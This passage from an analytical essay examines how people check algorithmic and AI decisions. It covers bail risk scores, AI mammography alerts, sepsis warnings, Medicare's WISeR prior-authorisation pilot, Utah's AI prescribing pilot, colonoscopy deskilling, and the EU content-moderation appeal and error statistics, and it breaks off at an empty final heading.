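The likely explanation is that judges have information the algorithm lacks, and most of them use it badly. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city saw each defendant's address, a description of the charges and any concerns a court officer had noted. Angelova and colleagues trained a new model to imitate each group of judges using only the facts the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so the extra information must have helped them. The worse judges underperformed theirs, which suggests that the extra information was mostly noise to them.

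Some of this noise is easy to identify. The worse judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became stricter with low-risk defendants after another defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford bail. A court could train judges on these points and tell them what happened to the people they released against the algorithm's advice, which judges seldom find out in a systematic way.

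*Man and machine* describes a study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. The judges were too lenient with high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and too strict with low-risk defendants who faced a serious one. A model that predicted the judges' decisions did better than the judges, presumably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

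### Error or legitimate discretion

Whether these results mean that judges should override less depends on what the judge is supposed to achieve. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases riskier people than necessary is failing at the assigned task. The results also hold when the researchers weight each type of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges weren't simply concentrating on the worst crimes.

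When sentencing, a judge may also consider what punishment the offender deserves and whether it will deter others, neither of which a risk score measures. Virginia's judges, for example, tended to depart from the software's advice in favour of defendants with a job. They may have misjudged the risk, but they could equally have wanted, reasonably, not to make someone unemployed. According to *Man and machine*, following the advice every time would probably have shortened sentences and slightly increased reoffending. Whether the judges were wrong to depart from it depends on how one weighs shorter sentences against more reoffending. The legislature had introduced the software to send fewer low-risk people to prison.

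Even for bail, a high override rate doesn't show that judges are careless. A judge may accept the score's ranking of who is riskier but disagree with where the state set the cut-off. Courts that want to supervise overrides should therefore look at the results of overrides over many cases.

### Scores that learn from past policing

Many critics have a more basic objection to risk scores, which The Intercept quotes Pilar Weiss, the director of a criminal justice reform group, as calling "flawed, racist, classist tools". They argue that the scores are built from data on arrests and convictions, which depend on where police patrol and whom they stop as well as on who commits crimes. If police search Black people more often, Black people will have longer records for the same behaviour and get higher scores. Leaving race out doesn't solve this, because other facts in the score are linked to race.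 Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger, for instance, and youth raises a person's score.

The usual reply is that judges look at the same records and add their own prejudices. This is a strong reply, and the evidence partly supports it. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. In the mid-Atlantic city, only about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

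But these studies usually count a new arrest as proof that a release was a mistake, a weakness that the reply overlooks. If police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who gives less weight to a Black defendant's record may be right about that person's behaviour and still look wrong in the data, while an algorithm trained on arrests will look right. Missed court dates are a better test, because the court records them and the police have little influence on them. When Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, they got similar results, so biased policing is unlikely to be the main reason the judges did worse than the algorithm.

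## Records from hospitals, insurers and prescribing pilots

Researchers who study bail can compare similar defendants by using a new law or the way courts assign judges to shifts. Such comparisons are rarely possible with records from hospitals and insurers, because these organizations choose where to introduce software and their staff often choose when to use it. The records can cover hundreds of thousands of people, but researchers have to work out how the cases that software checked differed from the rest.

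### A second look at German mammograms

In German breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide whether to invite the woman back for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of adding AI to this process at 12 screening sites. It covered 461,818 women between July 2021 and February 2023.

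The software tags the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of them, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepares a safety-net alert, which stays hidden unless the radiologist calls the examination normal. The alert then shows where the suspicious area is, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women, with these results:

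| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Software rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Site invited the woman back for tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. That count may be slightly high, because the second radiologist could have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of those women had cancer.

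The researchers also compared these women with the 201,079 whose radiologists both worked without the software. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 cancers per 1,000 women, a difference of about 8%. After statistical adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment therefore accounts for more than half of the main reported result.

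The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their case lists before choosing which program to use. Some read all the cases tagged normal in the AI program, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI program at first lacked a useful zoom function. This left more women with cancer in the comparison group and made the AI look worse than it was.

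To correct for this, the researchers estimated the probability *e* that a given pair of radiologists would use AI for an examination with a given tag. They then weighted each examination read with AI by 1 − *e* and each one read without it by *e*. If a pair used AI for nine in ten of its normal-tagged cases, each of those nine would get a weight of about 0.1, and the tenth about 0.9. The method can't correct for reasons for using AI that the researchers didn't measure. But when they tested it on a sham intervention that should have had no effect, the difference was only 0.8%. The 204 cancers found through alerts would also account for most of the adjusted difference by themselves. The result is probably about right, although some of the researchers work for the company that sells the software.

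It is less clear how much the women benefited. Of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous. The benefit to women was similarly unclear in the Swedish MASAI trial.

The "normal" tag affects how carefully radiologists look, although it doesn't check their work. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They still found 20 cancers in the tagged examinations. The median was 99 seconds for examinations with a safety-net alert, so most radiologists evidently looked again before deciding.

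### Drug and sepsis warnings

Rejecting half of all alerts is a low rate by the standards of older hospital software. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2018 that hospital doctors overrode 73% of the alerts studied. The researchers judged about 60% of these overrides appropriate, so doctors overrode roughly 44% of all alerts appropriately and 29% inappropriately. More recently, Penda's clinicians completely ignored only 23% of red alerts.

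These override rates aren't a fair way to rank doctors or software. Some systems warn about every possible drug interaction and others only about dangerous ones, and a clinician who clicks "accept" may still not act on the warning. A hospital can also lower its override rate by removing useless alerts or by pressuring doctors to obey them, and readers can't tell which it did from the rate alone.

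Ignoring a warning can be reasonable when most warnings are false. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model, made by the medical records software company Epic, would have sent alerts for 18% of the stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

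Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a better system at five American hospitals. They compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. However, clinicians may respond fastest on well-staffed wards, which such adjustments can't fully account for, or to patients with obvious symptoms whom they would have treated quickly anyway.

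### Software that reviews requests to Medicare

Insurers also check doctors' decisions and can refuse to pay. With prior authorisation, a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people, seldom required this until January 2026. It then began a pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, for services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. In each state, a private technology company reviews the requests.

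The doctor's office sends the company medical records that justify the treatment. In Texas, the software reads them as they arrive and asks for any missing documents, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR’s Texas Administrators Coordinate with TMA to Ease Transition*. If the records meet Medicare's criteria, the software can approve the request immediately. If it flags a problem, the request goes to a clinician. Virtix Health, which handles the requests in Washington state, says in *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* that AI can only approve requests and that a physician reviews every denial.

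The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the remaining steps. The company should normally decide within three days, or within two if waiting could endanger the patient. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to speak to a reviewer with expertise in the patient's condition. The doctor can file a formal appeal only after providing the treatment, billing Medicare and having the claim refused, so there is no formal appeal for a patient who goes without treatment. Few clinics will want to risk the cost of spinal surgery for the right to appeal.

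According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company that denies a treatment receives a share of what Medicare would have spent on it. The company loses that payment if the doctor successfully resubmits or appeals, and it is paid only once per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits. Both rules make a careless denial less profitable, but only when a doctor contests it.

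CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments to companies that score low on accuracy and speed. Records that EFF obtained through a lawsuit show that low scores cut payments by only 5–10%. For example, a company with a perfect score that earned $100 for each denial that stood would earn $100,000 from 1,000 such denials. If it became careless and its rate fell 10%, to $90, it would need only 112 more such denials to earn more than before. CMS's power to withhold payments altogether or remove a company from the pilot is probably a stronger deterrent, if companies believe the agency will use it.

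The first months went badly. According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, hospitals in Washington reported that procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete now needed four to eight weeks just for approval. CMS sent letters to four of the six companies about problems including 459 overdue decisions in New Jersey and "denial patterns that raise questions" at Virtix. According to EFF, Virtix had denied more requests than it approved. The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start. Hanson points out that the letters don't show whether any patient lost necessary care.

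### Fewer injections, for uncertain reasons

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared how often patients received the targeted services in the six pilot states and elsewhere, before and after the pilot began. In the first six months, patients in those states had 15% fewer steroid injections and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services than expected, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

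States differ in many ways, so the researchers also looked at services that Medicare had planned to include in the pilot but left out. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that use of these services fell by 2% in the pilot states and rose by 5% elsewhere. That difference wasn't statistically significant, which supports the view that the pilot caused the larger declines in the services it covered. But it goes in the same direction, so part of those declines may have another cause. The data also include patients without Medicare, which would make the pilot's effect look smaller, and patients who travel to another state for treatment would make it look larger. One Oklahoma cattle farmer told KFF Health News that he might go to Kansas for his injections (*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, 2026).

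The decline was greatest in the first three months, when review was most chaotic, which would be odd if careful review had caused it. Innovaccer, the company assigned to Ohio, had told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Much of the early decline may therefore have come from delays and paperwork, which discourage necessary and unnecessary treatment alike. Neprash says the key question is whether the care patients didn't receive was wasteful or necessary, which the data don't show. To find out, an independent panel could examine a random sample of denied and withdrawn requests, then follow the patients.

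### Whether the reviewer of a denial can be a real check

Two doctors told KFF Health News about denials that a careful reviewer should have caught. One had requested an injection in a patient's neck and received a refusal about the middle of the back. The other had recorded four times that a patient had no numbness, but the company refused the operation because of numbness. Doctors suspect that AI made such mistakes, though the head of the company that reviews Oklahoma's requests says he hasn't heard of AI inventing information. If the doctors' accounts are accurate, in each case a clinician either didn't open the file or didn't read it properly, whether or not AI made the mistake.

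Proper review would be affordable. EFF found that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 5,000 hours, or about ten full-time reviewers. However, CMS officials did not explain at a public session in July 2025 how thorough the required review had to be, according to Reed Smith's *CMS launches WISeR model to target waste*. CMS could ask companies to report how long reviewers keep each file open and how often they overrule the software's flag.

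In the best-known allegation about review speed, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a private insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical record in that time, so if the figure is right, the doctors were signing decisions that software had made.

Cigna replied that the software was not AI. It said the software matched billing codes for common, inexpensive tests with the diagnoses for which Cigna covers them, and stopped nobody from getting care because it ran after patients had received the tests. This defence has some merit, because if a plan doesn't cover a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who reads the whole file may have nothing to add. It then makes more sense to check the rule once than to check 300,000 applications of it. This is an argument for refusing claims automatically,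 but it doesn't support the idea that a doctor reviewed each one, and patients may reasonably object if an insurer tells them that one did.

Families sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in November 2023, alleging that it used estimates from software called nH Predict to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The software compares patients with earlier ones to estimate how long they will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers wanted stays to end within 1% of the predicted length. An employee with such a target has no real power to disagree with the software, however long they spend on a file.

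UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's care, and that physicians, not the tool, decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed and dismissed most of the others, without deciding whether the allegations were true. KFF Health News reports that 84% of commercial insurers in a survey published in 2025 said they used AI tools, but that insurers have consistently said AI doesn't deny requests for prior authorisation. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, note that these tools could also get patients treated sooner.

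The families' complaint also alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time. A letter from a member of Congress (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026) cites similar figures for private Medicare plans from the health department's inspector general, who reported that 75% of appealed denials were overturned, and 95% of those for care after a hospital stay.

Such figures cover only denials that were appealed, so they don't show what share of all denials are wrong. In the report with the 75% figure, patients and doctors had appealed only about 1% of denials, and they probably chose the strongest cases or added missing documents. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's physicians checked a random sample of prior authorisation denials and found that 13% of the requests had met Medicare's rules. That is a much better estimate of how often insurers wrongly refuse requests, and still a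 high rate for decisions about medical care. Neither figure separates denials that involved AI from those that didn't.

### From every prescription to a weekly sample in Utah

In Utah, AI makes some prescribing decisions and doctors check them. The state had already allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (2026), reports that a physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews each decision afterwards, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

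For acne, reviewing prescriptions afterwards instead of approving them beforehand seems a reasonable trade, since the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The state can also use the first 500 cases to estimate the error rate. If a physician checks *n* prescriptions and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). That limit is 3% after 100 cases without errors and 0.6% after 500.

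A weekly sample is much weaker. If a share *p* of prescriptions is wrong, a random sample of *n* contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Prescriptions in the sample | 5% are wrong | 1% are wrong | 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

Suppose the company updates its model and the error rate rises to 1%. A physician who checks 20 prescriptions a week would wait five and a half weeks on average before seeing the first error. If the system treated 1,000 patients a week, about 55 would have received a wrong prescription by then. This assumes the physician recognises every error. One who notices only half would wait about twice as long.

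Sampling also works poorly when errors are concentrated in a small group. A sample of 100 renewals can include at most 100 of the nearly 200 medications in Utah's other pilot, so a fault that affects one drug could go unnoticed for months. Reviewers would do better to check every prescription for the riskiest groups, such as patients who are pregnant or take several other drugs, and sample the rest. They could also go back to checking every case for a while after each update.

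### Colonoscopies after the software arrives

A physician who checks AI prescriptions must stay good at prescribing. The most direct evidence that doctors may lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies that these doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

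The obvious explanation for the drop is that the doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for known differences, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes, such as a different mix of patients or the time of year. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may have lost a habit of attention instead, which would be easier to recover.

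A later Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

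| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. Adjusting for the different patients the inexperienced doctors saw by then removed nearly all of the increase in their rate.

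The two studies conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to overlook, so it could have missed a loss of skill in finding them. The evidence is therefore weak both for and against a loss of skill. Learning with AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

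If deskilling does occur, doctors would become worse at catching the software's errors before care became visibly worse. Suppose software misses 10% of adenomas and the doctor finds 80% of those, so together they miss 2%. If the doctor finds only 60%, together they miss 4%. The number of missed adenomas has doubled, but the detection rate has fallen only from 98% to 96%. In practice, the hospital's records wouldn't show even that drop, because nobody counts the adenomas that both missed.

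In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) applies an argument like Bainbridge's to pathologists who examine bone marrow. If hospitals give AI the routine samples, the pathologists will see fewer ordinary cells and may stop noticing when the software has misclassified one. Gitau offers no data, but a hospital could test for this loss of skill by having doctors work without the software on a few randomly chosen days each month and comparing their results over the years. Patients examined on those days might lose some of the benefit of AI, so for scans and slides, old cases with known diagnoses would be better.

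## Transparency reports, appeals and audits of content moderation

Social media companies publish appeal figures for tens of millions of decisions, and it is easy to mistake the share of appeals that succeed for the share of all decisions that were wrong. The same mistake is possible with health insurance, where patients win most of their appeals but contest too few denials to show how many are wrong overall.

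The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish a transparency report with totals for their moderation in the EU in each half-year. They must also send a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose there to a public database. Reports on the second half of 2025 were the first to follow a common template. The template makes it easy to compare platforms, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*.

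### What the two records contain

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first of these reports from eight platforms with the 630 million statements the same platforms sent to the database. The table gives five of their results for actions platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their rules. It also shows the precision each company reports for its automated tools, and the tools' recall, which is the share of all violations they found.

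| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 20.9 million | none | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 30.0 million | 0.2 million | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The counts in a platform's report and in the database should match, because both cover the same actions. They nearly match for Facebook and Instagram. X's report was among the best of the eight, but X sent the database only about 220,000 statements in six months, all about illegal content. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams at X prepare the two records.

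The records are also inconsistent about how much of the work software does. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) says software removed 81% of the 23.8 million posts and other items that Facebook took down in the EU in the first half of 2025. But in the database for the second half of the year, neither Facebook nor Instagram marked a single decision as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, even though it usually acted on the day the post appeared. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already described these contradictions, and they persisted under the new template. TikTok's records are more consistent. Its database entries class 91% of decisions as fully automated, and according to Social Media Today's summary of its latest report, software made 94.1% of 104 million removals in the first half of 2026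 without human review.

YouTube's figures show that accuracy alone can be misleading. It reported that its tools classified 98.9% of posts correctly, although they found only 0.15% of violations. Both figures can be true because, if about 1.1% of the posts in YouTube's test broke a rule, software that flagged almost nothing would still classify nearly 99% of them correctly. The 0.15% figure is so low that YouTube may have measured it differently from other companies.

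The law requires companies to publish accuracy figures for their automated tools but not for their human reviewers. Outsiders therefore can't use the reports to check whether the reviewers are more accurate than the tools.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

In the law's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This doesn't mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong, and Meta's report on Facebook for the first half of 2025, which predates the template, has enough detail to show why.

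Users complained about 2.25 million removals, and Facebook restored 786,000 of the posts, so the reversal rate was 35%. But the complaints were equivalent to only 9.5% of the 23.8 million removals. The error rate also depends on the removals that nobody appealed:

error rate = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

Here *a* is the share of removals that users appealed, *r* is the reversal rate and *u* is the share of unappealed removals that were wrong. The first term is 9.5% of 35%, or 3.3%. The report gives no figure for *u*. If all the unappealed removals were correct, Facebook's error rate was 3.3%. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it was 35%. The difference between these rates amounts to about 7.5 million posts.

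Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) narrows the range by putting the share of correct removals on Facebook worldwide at more than 90%. If exactly 10% of the removals in the EU were wrong, Facebook wrongly removed 2.4 million posts there and restored only a third of them on appeal. About 7% of the unappealed removals would then have been wrong, and appealed removals would have been roughly five times as likely to be wrong. That is plausible, since people who know they posted spam have little reason to appeal.

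These figures are approximate because some of the complaints concerned posts that Facebook had removed before January and because, as Meta warns, "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

Users are also much more willing to complain about some removals than others:

| Rule | Removals made by software | Removals that users appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All removals reversed on appeal |
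|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity | 94% | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Spam | 99% | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |

Facebook reversed the same share of all removals under its cybersecurity rules as under its hateful conduct rules, but appeals against cybersecurity removals succeeded eight times as often. People whose posts are removed for hateful conduct appeal far more often and usually fail, perhaps because many of them disagree with the rule. The success rate of appeals can therefore be a misleading measure of how well Facebook enforces each rule.

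Appeals reveal even less about violations that a platform misses, because the person who posted the content won't complain that it is still there. Someone else has to see the post, report it and then object when the platform leaves it up. Facebook received 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary posts and removed the post in 10% of cases. It will receive no complaint about a hateful post if everyone who sees it approves of it. Missed violations may still be more common than wrongly flagged posts. With a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, Facebook's tools would catch 520 of every 1,000 violations, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 other posts. Moderators and users who report posts will find some of those 480.

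The company also decides which appeals succeed. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard reports that TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions that users complained about in the second half of 2025, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. A higher reversal rate does not necessarily mean less accurate moderation. By the companies' own precision figures, TikTok's tools were wrong on 2.4% of the posts they flagged, compared with 13.6% for YouTube's. TikTok may be more generous on appeal, and YouTube may receive more unfounded complaints. YouTube issued 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing such complaints, which could also deter users with a good case.

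Even a careful random sample depends on what the company counts as a correct decision. Meta has reviewers label samples to estimate how much forbidden content people see. Its estimate for nudity on Facebook and Instagram rose in late 2025, which Meta attributed largely to better reviewer training. If that is right, much of the increase came from changes in labeling rather than in what users saw.

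A company can lower its count of corrected mistakes by making it harder to complain. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta doesn't give users a proper way to challenge its decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

### Dispute bodies, the Oversight Board and auditors

Users who want a decision from someone outside the company can go to a certified dispute body. The largest set of published results comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre is free for users, and its staff ask the platform for the post and check whether the decision followed the platform's own rules. They were able to do this in about 2,900 disputes and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. The figure was 52% for removed posts and 63% for posts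 left up.

In another 7,400 disputes, the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre made a "default decision" for the user without seeing it. Counting these as reversals would raise the Centre's rate from 59% to 88%. Maynard calculates that platforms lost 85.5% of the out-of-court disputes decided in the second half of 2025, and suggests that stronger cases may reach this stage or that companies may be too lenient with themselves. However, default decisions probably explain most of this high rate. For the first half of 2025, the European Commission reported that dispute bodies overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases.

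The 59% isn't an error rate either. Three civil-society organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the disputes in which the Centre saw the post, and they presumably chose clear violations. Still, Facebook accepted 10% of complaints about posts it had left up, while the Centre overturned 55% of Facebook's decisions to leave posts up. Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap.

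Users who win often see no change, because the decisions aren't binding. Meta implemented the decision in 32% of Facebook disputes in the first half of 2025. The Centre told platforms about more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out. The Centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, and by then most people who were going to see a hateful post have seen it. Few users get this far; Maynard counts one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves.

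The Oversight Board handles far fewer cases but can ask Meta how its systems work. Its cases are good evidence of why automated enforcement fails, but not of how often, because the Board picks cases that raise important questions. Its influence comes mainly from its recommendations, such as the one that led Instagram's software to send posts about breast cancer to human reviewers. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. It says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it can. Exploring is a weak commitment, so the figure overstates how much Meta has changed because of the Board.

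The Digital Services Act also makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion on whether the company met its legal duties can be positive, positive with comments or negative. A company could get a positive opinion for publishing error indicators even if they showed many errors. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026) left out Temu and the pornography site XNXX because neither had published its audit by December 2025.

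### The account suspensions of 2025

In the summer of 2025, many people complained that Meta had wrongly disabled their Facebook and Instagram accounts. BBC News reported in July that Meta had falsely accused some of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Three people got their accounts back only after journalists took up their cases. Meta admitted that a technical error had suspended some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts.

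Meta's figures for the first half of the year cover only the beginning of this episode, but they show how many people such mistakes can affect. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU, 97% of them automatically. Nearly all of these closures came under "account integrity", Meta's category for fake accounts and similar problems, leaving about 2.4 million accounts closed for other reasons. The owners of these accounts made around 960,000 complaints, and Facebook restored 305,000 accounts, or one for every eight it had closed, though a few of those may date from earlier closures. Meta's own appeals therefore helped many people, but their success also means that many people had lost their accounts without good reason.

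Users whose complaints Meta rejected had little chance elsewhere. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about suspensions in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 by the following March. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the Centre could review fewer than 150 because it didn't have the evidence for the rest. It overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, but they often say they can't find it or send something else, such as the user's profile text. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of 4,600 eligible cases. In the others, users could get a default decision in their favour, but their accounts could remain suspended.

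People whom Meta had accused of sharing child abuse material were probably worse off still. They faced the most damaging accusation but couldn't take their disputes to the Centre, which doesn't handle them under that policy. There are good reasons to limit who may look at such material.

The Oversight Board describes one way software can disable an innocent person's account. Each removal can count as a violation by the user, and automated removals happen so fast that violations can accumulate before anyone reviews them. It is unclear whether this caused the suspensions in 2025. Meta has agreed for the first time to let the Board review how it disables accounts.

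### Languages with weaker enforcement

Platforms must publish accuracy figures only for the EU's 24 official languages, and many don't cover all of them. In the first reports under the common template, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave figures by country instead, which can hide poor performance in a minority language such as Hungarian in Slovakia.

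Meta's older report gives more detail. The table's last column shows the share of software-removed posts that Facebook later restored. The reviewers work on both Facebook and Instagram, but the number of reviewers per million users is based on Facebook's monthly users in the countries named.

| Language | Reviewers | Reviewers per million users | Automatic removals later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
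| German (Germany and Austria) | 635 | 17 | 18.5% |
| Italian (Italy) | 343 | 9 | 23.1% |
| Polish (Poland) | 135 | 6 | 9.7% |
| Slovak (Slovakia) | 69 | 21 | 9.8% |
| Latvian (Latvia) | 3 | 3 | 10.2% |

Slovak users may be less well served than these measures suggest. digiQ, a Slovak organisation, appealed to Appeals Centre Europe over hate speech that platforms had not removed, and the Centre overturned the platforms in 84% of the cases it could review. Most of the posts had either got past the platforms' filters or never been assessed. Slovak-speaking reviewers can't assess posts that aren't sent to them. The low reversal figure may also result from weak detection, since software that removes only the most obvious violations in a language will make few wrongful removals.

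Meta's average is even less informative. Across Facebook and Instagram, Meta restored 4.1% of what its software had acted on, while Facebook's lowest figure for any single EU language was 5.9%, for Slovenian. The average seems to include a lot of material that has no language and that Meta rarely restores, such as fake accounts.

Outside Europe there is less information and probably more error. Internal documents leaked by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen showed that software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time, according to EFF. That was more than five years ago, and newer models handle Arabic much better, but researchers in the region still report excessive removals. EFF attributes this partly to flawed training data, which better models alone won't fix. Companies hired few speakers of Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili to label the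 training examples in those languages, so the examples contain mistakes and biases.

Other companies' staffing figures are hard to use. YouTube reported 6,024 reviewers who work in no particular language but didn't explain what those reviewers do. X reported slightly more English-speaking reviewers than total reviewers.

### One mistake and many removals

After a reviewer wrongly added the cartoon about Colombian police to Meta's bank of forbidden images, 215 people appealed the removal of their copies. They were probably a small minority of those affected. If users appealed as often as they did on Facebook in the EU in 2025, the mistake led to around 2,300 removals. Each removal could also have counted against the user's account.

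According to Meta's report, the company monitors how many users appeal against matches with each stored item and how often they succeed, and reviewers recheck the item if the numbers are abnormal. The Colombian cartoon stayed in the bank even though nearly all the appeals succeeded. Meta could have caught it much sooner with a simple rule to recheck any item whose first five appeals all succeed. If 35% of appeals normally succeed, five successes in a row would happen by chance for only about one item in 190. The rule would not help with images that few people share, because those may never attract five appeals.

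Decisions to leave a post up can spread in the same way. When several people report the same content as illegal, Meta applies the first reviewer's decision to the duplicate reports. This saves time and prevents contradictory answers, but further reports of a real threat may not lead to a second review.

### Looser enforcement and fewer moderators

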